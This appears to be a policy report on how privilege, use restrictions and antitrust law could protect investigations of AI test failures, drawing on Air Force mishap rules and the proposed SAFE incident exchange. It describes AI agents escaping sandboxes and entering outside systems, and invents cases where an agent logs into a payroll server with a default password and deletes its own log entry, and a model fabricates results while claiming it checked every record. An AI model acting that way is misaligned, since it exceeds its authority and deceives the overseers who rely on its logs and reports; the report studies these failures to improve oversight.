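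The inspector general of the US health department concluded in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025) that the programme had fallen short of its national aims. By 2019, more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. But from 2010 to 2022, only 3 to 13 organisations a year sent data to the national database meant to spread the lessons. The share of hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered harm fell only from 27% in 2008 to 25% in 2018.

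These figures don't show that the privilege failed to make doctors more candid. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations*, an earlier evaluation, found that 31 of 74 organisations could not contribute to the national database because they did not use its standard format. Hospitals' own reporting systems also missed about half of harmful events. But both evaluations found that uncertainty about what the law protects made some hospitals reluctant to share. In March 2026, more than 20 years after Congress passed the act, HHS OIG closed its recommendation to clarify the limits on the national database's use of hospitals' information.

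Some of that uncertainty comes from lawsuits over records that hospitals must keep anyway. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the federal privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required. Under an AI law modelled on the act, a developer likewise could not expect to shield an incident report that California requires just by sending a copy to a safety organisation.

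### Cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. If they follow the act's rules, they can't be sued for sharing, and they don't lose an existing privilege by giving the information to the federal government. The act might cover the software flaw that let an AI agent leave its sandbox, but it would be much harder to apply to evidence that a model deceives its testers.

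This protection has also been unreliable. The act lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it the next month, but only until 30 January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies that have shared information after that date are protected only if Congress has renewed the act again.

A second law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, comes closer to a use restriction. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious cyber incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Litigants cannot obtain the report or use it as evidence, and regulators generally may not base enforcement on information they learned only from it. Plaintiffs can still seek the company's logs and other records. The duty to report depends on a final rule, which the government had postponed to at least May 2026.

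Schwarcz and colleagues argue that neither law addresses the main problem, because both deal with disclosing information and assume that companies have already written it down. A company has little to share if a lawyer has told investigators not to produce a report.

### Europe's aviation rules

EU Regulation 376/2014 gives individuals more protection from their employers than any of these American laws. It has applied since November 2015 and requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report significant safety problems within 72 hours. Neither governments nor employers may use the reports to assign blame. An employer may not penalise someone for what they reported unless that person acted with wilful misconduct or showed a severe and obvious disregard for risk. National authorities may not prosecute an unintentional violation that they know about only from a report, although national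 criminal law can override this.

Every organisation covered by the EU regulation must also consult its staff and adopt internal rules on fair treatment. An AI engineer who had configured a test badly would benefit from similar rules. But the EU introduced the duty to report and the protections together, as Denmark had, so it is hard to tell how much the protections made people more candid.

This protection limits public access to information. The Dutch broadcaster RTL asked for information related to the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that the regulation keeps information about reported occurrences from the press as well as the public.

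### When competitors share findings

Only one of these protections, in the 2015 cyber act, deals with competition law. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival how an agent escaped from a sandbox is not in itself such an agreement. The risk is greater if the companies then agree on a response, such as releasing no new models until all of them have fixed the flaw. That might be sensible, but it would also deprive customers of a product that one company could have offered sooner.

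On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. A cautious lawyer could cite the case as a reason to keep engineers from exchanging information with competitors, even though it does not concern the exchange of test results and a complaint does not show how a court will rule.

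Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published later, in November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Cybersecurity has precedents for both agency guidance and a statutory exemption from antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Congress added an exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but it does not cover price-fixing or dividing up markets. Guidance is probably enough for exchanging technical findings, although private plaintiffs could still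 sue. A joint decision to delay models would need firmer legal protection.

### What would need a new law

A company's own promises and contracts can't create a privilege or stop a regulator from using what it learns. Those protections need legislation, and a state could provide only some of them.

A state such as California could bar its attorney general from using a developer's incident report as evidence against the developer. It could also create a privilege for safety investigations, which would apply in California's courts and in federal courts when they decide claims under California law. The privilege would not normally apply to claims under federal law, and another state's courts might not respect it. Since an AI incident can harm people in every state, a company could not rely on such a privilege when deciding what to write down.

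| Protection | Company alone | State law | Act of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discipline for what employees tell investigators | Yes, as a promise | Yes, as a duty on employers in the state | Yes, nationwide |
| Independent custodian | Yes, but courts can demand its files | Yes, with protection mainly in that state's courts | Yes, with protection in all US courts |
| Ban on regulators using a report | No | State officials only | Federal and state officials |
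| Privilege in lawsuits | No | Mainly for claims under that state's law | All US courts |
| Antitrust exemption | No | Only for conduct that the state directs and supervises | Yes |

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a legal privilege for a company's investigation of a cyberattack. The company would keep the privilege even if it shared the results with insurers, regulators or business partners. In exchange, it would have to disclose standard facts about the attack. They would not extend the privilege to routine security work, because they found little sign that fear of disclosure distorts it. Their reasoning would support protecting an AI developer's inquiry into why an agent escaped, but not ordinary test results that the developer already had.

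Even a privilege created by Congress would not protect a report everywhere. If a developer gave its analysis to the EU's AI Office, voluntarily or on demand, the privilege would not stop the European Commission from using the analysis to justify a fine.

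## How would a two-track system for AI test results work?

Several groups have proposed ways for companies to report AI incidents. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal closest to the Air Force's safety investigation. It would collect confidential reports from companies and turn them into shared advice.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, published a draft of SAFE eight days later. By then the alliance had more than 120 members, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The drafters included Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems three weeks earlier.

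Members would report an AI system that enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no right to. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would therefore have to report such an event even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, which was Anthropic's first explanation for its own incidents.

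The draft sets these deadlines:

- as soon as possible, tell the organisations affected
- within 72 hours, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data
- within four business days, send SAFE a confidential report
- within 30 days, publish a preliminary factual report
- within 90 days, give an update on the fix

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a cautious lawyer could find grounds for delay. SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend ways to prevent them, such as blocking every network connection that a test does not need.

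A confidential report paired with a public one looks a little like a two-track regime, but the company would write both, and no outsider would have to check whether they were complete. The draft also offers no legal protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a vendor's newsletter, quotes the line "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and points out that a plaintiff could demand the same records that a company had preserved to help others.

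Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE lacks a neutral body like NASA, since the participating organisations would run it and governments could only observe. He once reported himself to NASA for straying into controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, and he was willing to do so because he trusted NASA to be neutral.

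SAFE was still a proposal on 2 September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

### Earlier proposals

Wei and Heim offer a framework with seven dimensions for comparing reporting systems, rather than a finished design. They drew it from research on AI governance and on nine civilian industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table applies the seven dimensions to SAFE and to the Air Force, which Wei and Heim did not study.

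| Dimension | SAFE draft | The Air Force's two investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning in one, accountability in the other |
| Who reports to whom | Members report to the exchange | Witnesses give evidence to boards that a commander convenes |
| Type of incident | Security failures involving AI | Accidents |
| Level of harm | Unauthorised actions, harmful or not, and some near misses | Mainly mishaps that did harm |
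| Enforcement | Voluntary to join, with duties for members | Compulsory after serious mishaps |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential for some witnesses in the safety investigation |
| What happens afterwards | Shared recommendations, and a public factual report where appropriate | Private recommendations, and a public report by the legal board |

An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), proposes that developers tell only governments about their training methods, upcoming training runs and planned uses. They would share information about test results, dangerous capabilities, near misses and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive other developers' information only if it contributed its own.

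The paper is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the state laws and the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. But the overlap it identified between the two kinds of information is still a problem. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard that rivals could use, but it also improves the product.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving a government agency much more power. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, even if it did no harm.

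The company would have to notify the agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega's proposal covers only models already available to the public, but Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for models they use internally.

These proposals take their main examples from civilian industries. Ortega, for instance, relies on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The design below instead applies the Air Force's rules to AI testing, and borrows from the proposals where those rules don't fit. It is an illustration, and no company or government has agreed to use it.

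### An invented incident

Suppose an AI company is testing how well an unreleased model repairs databases. An agent finds a network connection that an engineer left open by mistake. It uses the connection to reach a payroll company's server, logs in with a default password, and looks through a list of files. It changes nothing on the server, but then deletes the record of the login from its own activity log.

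The engineer had skipped a second sandbox check that would have found the open connection. Two weeks earlier, a manager had told teams in a memo about the model's launch to postpone such checks if they were behind schedule.

### Which results should trigger an inquiry?

The Air Force grades mishaps by injury and cost, and this event caused neither. A trigger based on harm would suit AI testing badly, because companies test models to find problems before anyone gets hurt. It would make more sense to look at what the model did. A company would have to report a result if a model:

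- acted outside its test environment without permission, as in SAFE's draft
- hid its actions from the people or software monitoring it, except in a test designed to provoke this, as in the state laws
- contradicted a written safety claim that the company was relying on, as in Ortega's proposal but extended to unreleased models

The exception for tests should end as soon as an agent reaches an outside system. Otherwise, the company could argue that the payroll incident was part of a test and therefore exempt. Experience with data breaches suggests that companies do use such exceptions. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data. Companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

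A company could get around the condition about written claims by making its claims so vague that no result would contradict them. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers exploiting unclear reporting rules by denying that faults were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified. Someone outside the company would therefore need to review the claims before testing began.

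Outside access would probably lead to few inquiries, since Anthropic's first search of its records would have led to only three. But concealment may be much more common than that search suggests, and investigators could not look closely at every case. A short confidential notice would probably be enough for minor cases.

A dangerous capability might not need an open inquiry if the model never leaves the laboratory. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no victim and no mistake to investigate. The priority then is to tell officials and other developers quickly.

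When several runs fail for the same reason, it would be sensible to cover them with one inquiry, although Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not settled when repeated failures count as a single incident.

None of these triggers would work if the company kept quiet. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course without a report from the pilot, whereas the public learned of the recent AI incidents only because companies chose to disclose them. The payroll company might notice a strange login, but it probably wouldn't know whose agent was responsible. The duty to report would therefore need a penalty for concealment, as in Denmark's aviation law.

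### Who would convene the inquiries?

A committee of the company's directors would be a better choice than the chief executive to convene the protected inquiry. The chief executive is the nearest equivalent to an Air Force commander, who can convene a safety board because he has authority over the unit involved, but a chief executive may have promised investors a launch date. The investigators could be employees, since they would need to know the company's systems and start within hours, but none should have worked on the model or report to anyone who did. At least one should be as senior as the manager who wrote the memo, in line with the Air Force's rule on rank.

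A public body with its own legal powers should convene the open inquiry, rather than the company. OpenAI decided what METR could examine after the Hugging Face incident, and a public body would not have to accept such limits. The NTSB is a possible model. It can't regulate anyone, and it lets companies and outside experts take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim suggest that companies are more willing to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

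An NTSB for AI would need a law, a budget and people who understand frontier models. Until one existed, a company could agree in advance to let an independent group investigate incidents, on terms the company could not change after an incident. This would be weaker than a public inquiry, but stronger than letting the company set the terms once it knows what investigators might find.

### Preserving the logs and the model

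Evidence about an AI system can be lost as easily as evidence at a crash site if a company overwrites its logs, updates the model, or shuts down the temporary computers it used for a test.

SAFE's draft has a useful list of what to keep, including the instructions the agent received, the commands it sent to other software, system settings, credentials, records of approvals, and the exact versions of the model and its safeguards. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping organisational records, such as lists of accepted risks and descriptions of how staff were supposed to raise concerns. Those records could show whether the engineer had anyone to ask for more time.

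The agent in this case altered its own log, so investigators would compare that log with the payroll company's records and with network records the agent could not reach. An Nvidia executive told Axios that he thinks of the harness, the software through which an agent acts, as its flight recorder. That analogy holds only if the harness stores its records where the agent cannot edit them.

If the company keeps training the model during the inquiry, the version investigators examine in the third week will differ from the one that entered the payroll server. The company should therefore save an exact copy within hours and give the open investigators its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later altered the copy, its hash would no longer match the one the investigators hold.

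A two-track investigation is in one respect easier for an AI incident than for a military crash, because the two teams can examine identical copies of the model at the same time instead of sharing one wreck. The company can keep working with another copy.

Repeating the test with a saved copy of the model might not reproduce what happened, because a model may respond differently to the same instructions and the payroll company will probably have changed its password. The saved copy could also be stolen, so investigators have good reason to examine it on the company's own secure computers. If the agent had copied the model to an outside server, finding and disabling that outside copy would take priority over both inquiries.

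The company would also need a list of every model it had developed from the saved version, since they might share the fault, just as aircraft of the same type can share a defect. Work on these models could continue during the inquiry, but the company should check each one for the fault before releasing it.

### What would both inquiries receive?

Both inquiries should receive complete originals of anything that existed before the investigation began, including the logs, the system settings, the saved model and the manager's memo. The same applies to what the model wrote during the test, including any written reasoning, which is the closest equivalent to raw flight recorder data.

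Investigators might also question the model after a test or repeat the test with different settings. Under the Air Force's approach, the protected inquiry's experiments would count as part of its analysis, like a photograph of a staged reconstruction. The open investigators would run their own experiments on their own copy of the model.

If a company has a record of every command an agent gave, investigators don't need to promise confidentiality to find out what the agent did, which is a good reason to protect very little. But the logs don't show why the engineer skipped the check. She might tell investigators something the company is unlikely to have written down, for example that three other teams skip it too because people who ask for more time don't get the best projects afterwards.

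Employees also notice problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those services were already in use, so the share might differ in testing.

After hearing the engineer, investigators on the protected track would want the other three teams' sandbox settings. These are ordinary records, so the open inquiry should receive them too, but without an explanation of why anyone asked for them.

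### Who could promise confidentiality?

In the Air Force, the board's president can make the promise. At the AI company, the lead investigator of the protected inquiry should make it, because the engineer's manager has too much at stake and the company's lawyers don't work for her. As in the military, the investigator would make the promise only to people who seemed reluctant to talk and whose accounts the inquiry needed.

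The manager could also receive a promise, which would cover what he said about the memo but not the memo itself. The company should not be able to obtain one, because it might then protect embarrassing records by handing them to the investigators as part of a confidential statement.

Without a new law, the promise would not bind a court or regulator. The investigator would have to tell the engineer this before she spoke, and the engineer might reasonably decide to say less.

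She would also have less support than many airline employees. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs some of its reporting programmes in partnership with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. If the company broke its promise, she might have nobody to take up her case. A signed contract she could enforce in court would be better than a general policy against blame.

### What could the protected report be used for?

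The company could use the report to repair the sandbox, retrain the model, stop similar tests or delay the launch, but not to dismiss the engineer or defend itself against a claim by the payroll company. It also should not be able to tell customers that a confidential investigation had found the model safe, because they would have no way to check.

Deciding what regulators should be able to do with the report is harder. If they could not read it, only the company would know the most serious findings, but if they could use it to impose a fine, employees and managers would be more guarded. One compromise is to let regulators read the report and order safety measures, but not base a penalty on it. Ortega's agency could work this way, because its main power is to require improvements. But this might not reassure companies much, since an order to stop testing could cost them far more than a fine.

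### Keeping dangerous details out of public reports

If the agent had escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a good analysis of the escape would also help attackers.

The rules should separate secrecy about the flaw from secrecy about the engineer's statement, because the two have different purposes. Both inquiries and the company that makes the software would need to know about the flaw, but the public could wait until there was a fix. The open inquiry should never see the engineer's confidential statement, however harmless its contents. If one label covered both kinds of secrecy, the company could withhold evidence of the flaw from the open investigators by calling it confidential, or withhold the launch memo from the public by calling it dangerous.

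Accascina proposes keeping reports to SAFE confidential and making the lessons public. Any exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks but would not have the final say on publication. These are good rules for the AI company's reports too, but when a time limit ends, the information should be reviewed again rather than released automatically, because some information, such as a method for making a weapon, may never be safe to publish.

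SAFE's 30-day deadline would suit the open inquiry's first public report, as long as the report kept to the facts and left out early explanations, which may need correcting, as Anthropic's did.

### How would rival developers learn the lesson?

After a crash, air force headquarters can order every unit to inspect its hydraulic lines. Rival AI companies have no common commander, so a warning from one to another is only advice. Ortega's agency would make every relevant developer in its own country fix the fault, but developers abroad could ignore the agency.

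A voluntary network is easier to set up, but it depends on companies choosing to join. When the US railway regulator copied NASA's aviation reporting system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim, and some of those later left because they thought the system was ineffective. SAFE could also struggle if the largest developers stay out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, so the two networks, which both include Microsoft, would at least need a way to pass on each other's warnings.

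The reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose would give companies a reason to contribute, but it would exclude some developers that badly need help, such as a small company with a poorly built sandbox. Accascina warns that outsiders would keep making mistakes that members already understood, and that those mistakes would eventually hurt members too. It would be better to send urgent warnings to everyone who runs such tests. Detailed analysis could go only to companies that contribute their own and accept a use restriction.

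AI companies can also share lessons as software. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests publishing reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. After the payroll incident, other developers could receive a small program that checks a sandbox for the same open connection. They could use it without knowing which company had the incident. This avoids much of the difficulty of writing a sanitised report in an industry with so few developers.

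This would work less well for the agent's attempt to hide what it had done. A developer could train its model to pass a test for concealment without making the model more honest in other situations. A program also cannot convey what the engineer said about her colleagues' fear of asking for more time. Investigators could share that only as a general finding that did not identify her.

### Where each piece of evidence would go

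The table shows how the design would apply to the payroll incident if a new law supported the use restriction and the engineer had been promised confidentiality.

| Evidence | Which inquiry gets it | What the public sees | What rival developers get | What it may be used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity and network logs | Both | A timeline, without passwords or personal data | Technical signs of the same problem | Prevention, discipline, regulation and lawsuits |
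| The model's outputs, including its written reasoning | Both | Extracts that do not reveal a dangerous method | Longer extracts, under an agreement | Prevention, discipline, regulation and lawsuits |
| The engineer's confidential statement | Protected inquiry only | Nothing | Nothing | Prevention only |
| The manager's launch memo | Both | The relevant parts, without trade secrets | The same as the public | Prevention, discipline, regulation and lawsuits |
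| The protected inquiry's causal analysis | Protected inquiry only | Nothing directly; the open inquiry publishes its own conclusions | A sanitised version | Prevention only, including safety orders by a regulator |
| The fix, once the company has made it | Both | A description that does not help attackers | Recommended settings and a reusable test | Prevention, discipline, regulation and lawsuits |

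The Air Force treats its investigators' recommendations as privileged, but a change to the sandbox is a fact that anyone with access can observe. The design therefore protects the investigators' reasons for recommending the fix, but not the fix itself.

Investigators in the open inquiry could probably reconstruct most of this incident without the engineer's statement. The network records would show the open connection, and the memo would help explain why nobody had found it. The payroll company could use both in a claim. But if the manager had given the same instruction aloud, the investigators might have blamed the engineer alone.

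## Could defence agencies use safety privilege for their own AI tests?

A defence agency could protect some of its investigations of AI failures without a new law, because the safety privilege already belongs to the executive branch. But the privilege depends on the military's definition of a mishap, which requires some kind of harm. The existing rules fit an AI system that crashes an aircraft quite well, but mostly don't fit one that deceives its testers without breaking anything. The invented cases below are all set in the US Air Force.

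### A drone crashes

A 600-pound drone that cost $300,000 uses AI to choose landing sites. On a test flight it mistakes a pond for a clearing and sinks.

The Department of Defense counts an event as a mishap if it causes death, injury, illness or property damage that nobody intended. Nobody meant to sink the drone, so the sinking is a mishap. Because the military counts drones as aircraft, it is an aviation mishap, and investigators can promise confidentiality to a reluctant witness.

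The loss of a crewed aircraft is always a Class A mishap, but the Department of Defense does not apply that rule to drones weighing less than 1,320 pounds. Their class depends on injuries and cost, so a cost of $300,000 makes this a Class C mishap. The rules still require a safety investigation. Read literally, they also require a legal investigation, because the military has lost an aircraft.

Damage that testers intend or expect is exempt. For drones used as targets or on certain test missions, the Department of the Air Force applies this exemption only if the damage happened at a planned time and for an anticipated reason, so it would not cover the pond.

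Another exemption could matter more for AI. If a commander decides that a mission is worth the risk of losing a drone, the loss is not a reportable mishap. The command's safety office only has to email the Air Force's chief of safety a short account naming whoever accepted the risk. If the military treats cheap drones as expendable, a recurring software fault might appear only as a series of these emails.

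### An officer rejects a dangerous recommendation

During a battle, an AI planning tool recommends an air strike on a building where friendly soldiers are sheltering. An officer recognises the building and rejects the recommendation.

Nothing was damaged, so this is not a mishap. The Department of Defense tells staff to consider treating such an event as a near miss, under their own service's guidance. The closest Air Force category is probably a hazard. Everyone must report the hazards they identify, and supervisors must remove them or reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But hazard investigations are not privileged, and investigators are not allowed to promise anyone confidentiality.

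If the officer had approved the strike and soldiers had died, it would have been a friendly fire mishap. Safety and legal investigations would have followed, and the Air Force could have promised witnesses confidentiality. Without a death, it could not make that promise, even though the software error would be the same.

The Department of Defense's provision for complex systems and military-unique equipment covers only mishaps, as does the Air Force's version, though it otherwise seems well suited to an AI planning tool. The head of a military department can authorise promises "in individual cases" for national security reasons, but the instruction is unclear about whether such a case must be a mishap. Even if near misses qualify, few officers would ask the Secretary of the Air Force to authorise a promise for a routine one.

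The officer would have some protection without the privilege. The Air Force says even non-privileged safety reports may be used only to prevent mishaps, although legal investigators can use the underlying evidence. A commander apparently could not cite the hazard report to discipline someone for relying on the tool, but could use the tool's logs.

The U.S. Air Force also has an online system for voluntary safety reports. Safety staff remove identifying details from aviation reports before entering the reports in a database. The form requires an aircraft type, so someone reporting a problem with a planning tool might not know what to enter.

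### A model deceives its testers

Engineers in an Air Force laboratory ask a model to check 1,000 maintenance records for errors. It checks half, invents results for the rest, and reports that it has checked them all.

A dishonest model is at most a hazard, and somebody would first have to recognise it as one. The Air Force sorts hazard reports into aviation, ground, space and weapons, and such a model does not obviously fit any of these categories.

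If the model had damaged laboratory equipment, the event would probably be a ground mishap. The investigators' analysis would then be privileged, but they would need special approval to promise confidentiality. It is unclear whether deleting files would count as property damage, because the Department of Defense's definition mentions facilities, equipment, property and materiel but not data.

| | Drone crash | Rejected air strike | Deceptive model |
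|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mishap? | Yes | No | No |
| Closest Air Force category | Aviation mishap | Hazard | Hazard, if someone recognises it as one |
| Is the investigators' analysis privileged? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a witness get a promise of confidentiality? | Yes, if reluctant | No | No |
| What would change the answers? | A commander accepting the risk of loss beforehand | Deaths or damage | Damage to equipment |

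The Air Force faces a similar problem with nuclear weapons, but there it relies on a duty to report near misses instead of a promise of secrecy. Staff must report certain faults in nuclear equipment and procedures even if they cause no harm, and investigations of these faults are not privileged. The Air Force instruction that sets these rules contains no evidence of how many faults go unreported.

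The Air Force can also conduct a safety study, which looks for a common cause behind two or more events. One example the Air Force gives is a set of radar failures that nobody would otherwise have to report. A study of several deceptive models could work the same way. It would be privileged if it drew on privileged data, but that would not let investigators promise confidentiality to new witnesses.

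The Department of Defense and the Air Force could extend promises of confidentiality to AI tests by changing their instructions, but judges would still have to decide whether the privilege applied. The government could argue, as it did in *Machin*, that disclosure would hamper an important defence programme. A litigant could reply that the courts accepted the privilege for accident investigations, not for ordinary software testing.

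### Privilege and classification

Information about a military AI failure can be both privileged and classified. Classification protects information that could harm national security if it got out, such as a paint pattern that makes a drone's software mistake a tank for a lorry. The safety privilege protects statements and conclusions even if they would be useless to an enemy.

Suppose a programmer tells safety investigators in confidence that her manager wanted the software finished, so she never tested it on painted vehicles. A legal investigator with the right security clearance could learn about the paint pattern but could not read her statement. A safety officer without a clearance might be able to read the statement if it revealed nothing about the pattern.

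An agency could have good reasons to classify a flaw in an AI tool, so that enemies can't exploit it, and also to claim privilege, so that programmers keep talking to investigators. The Air Force sends classified mishap reports over a secure network and puts the unclassified parts in its ordinary safety database.

Classification without privilege would not protect the programmer from her superiors, because a manager with a clearance could read her statement and use it against her. Classification can also hide an embarrassing failure from people who cannot check whether the secrecy is justified. Judges can correct excessive claims of privilege, as in *Lofgren*, but they tend to be more cautious about overruling the military on national security.

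### What must the military test and report?

Rules written specifically for military AI seem to cover design, testing and approval more than the reporting of failures. The main one is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It sets guidelines meant to make failures of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the US government has deliberately left vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. It is unclear how the directive applies to AI that proposes plans to commanders, so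 it might not cover the tool that recommended the air strike, and the model in the laboratory is not a weapon.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum also aims to ensure that AI systems in use are robust and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The privacy group EPIC viewed the memorandum much less favourably in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A requirement that systems be controllable gives testers a reason to look for deception, but it does not in itself oblige them to tell anyone outside the military what they find.

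Federal law requires major weapons programmes to undergo testing under realistic conditions, called operational testing, before full production. The Pentagon's director of operational testing reports to Congress, so a serious AI failure in one of those tests could become known outside the military. A planning tool bought as ordinary software might never go through that process.

Congress has also used its annual defence acts to regulate military AI. The act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. This should make test results easier to compare, but assessing a model is different from reporting its failures.

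The 2027 act was still a bill in early December 2026. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A provision by Senator Mark Kelly would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). It deals with who decides to use force, so it would not necessarily require a report when an officer rejects a dangerous recommendation.

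### Would an AI company speak freely to the Pentagon?

A defence agency that tests a commercial model may need the company's help to explain a failure. For example, the Air Force might know that its drone mistook a pond for a clearing, but not which images the company used to train the model.

Investigators could promise confidentiality to the company's engineers if they took part in the safety investigation after the drone crash, but not after the laboratory test. Even when investigators can make that promise, it may not protect the company from what it fears most, which is losing the contract. The rules do not list contract decisions among the forbidden uses, and they allow uses that prevent mishaps, which arguably include dropping an unreliable model.

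An established aircraft manufacturer may have less to fear, because the Air Force cannot easily find another company to redesign the Osprey's gearboxes, whereas it might replace one AI model with another fairly quickly.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how badly relations with an AI supplier can break down. The two sides fell out in February 2026 over issues including the use of the company's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

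Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the government had acted under two laws. By April the courts had issued opposite interim rulings. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon.

At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that did not trust the model could simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess the Defense Secretary.

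The courts remained divided over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported on 28 August that Judge Rita Lin, in California, had ruled one unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

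The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon punishes companies for reporting dangerous test results. Still, other suppliers could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon can exclude them from its own contracts and from its contractors' work, and that a court may not stop it. The appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A company might worry that reporting hidden or unpredictable behaviour in its model would help the government make a similar argument.

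A safety warning can also look like an attempt to restrict the customer. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). If a company told the Air Force not to use its model to choose targets because the model confuses ambulances with military lorries, an official might treat the warning as engineering advice or as a reason to end the contract.

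Despite the dispute, Anthropic told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses its researchers found, which is some evidence on the other side. But those weaknesses were in other people's systems, and a company would probably find it harder to admit that its own model had deceived a military customer.

An agency could make this easier by agreeing in the contract not to exclude the company solely because of a safety report, while keeping the right to stop using the model. It could also have the company report to a safety office separate from the officials who award contracts, much as the Air Force separates its two investigations. But if the agency dropped the company a few months later, the company would struggle to prove that the report was the reason.

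## Who loses when safety findings are withheld, and what limits the loss?

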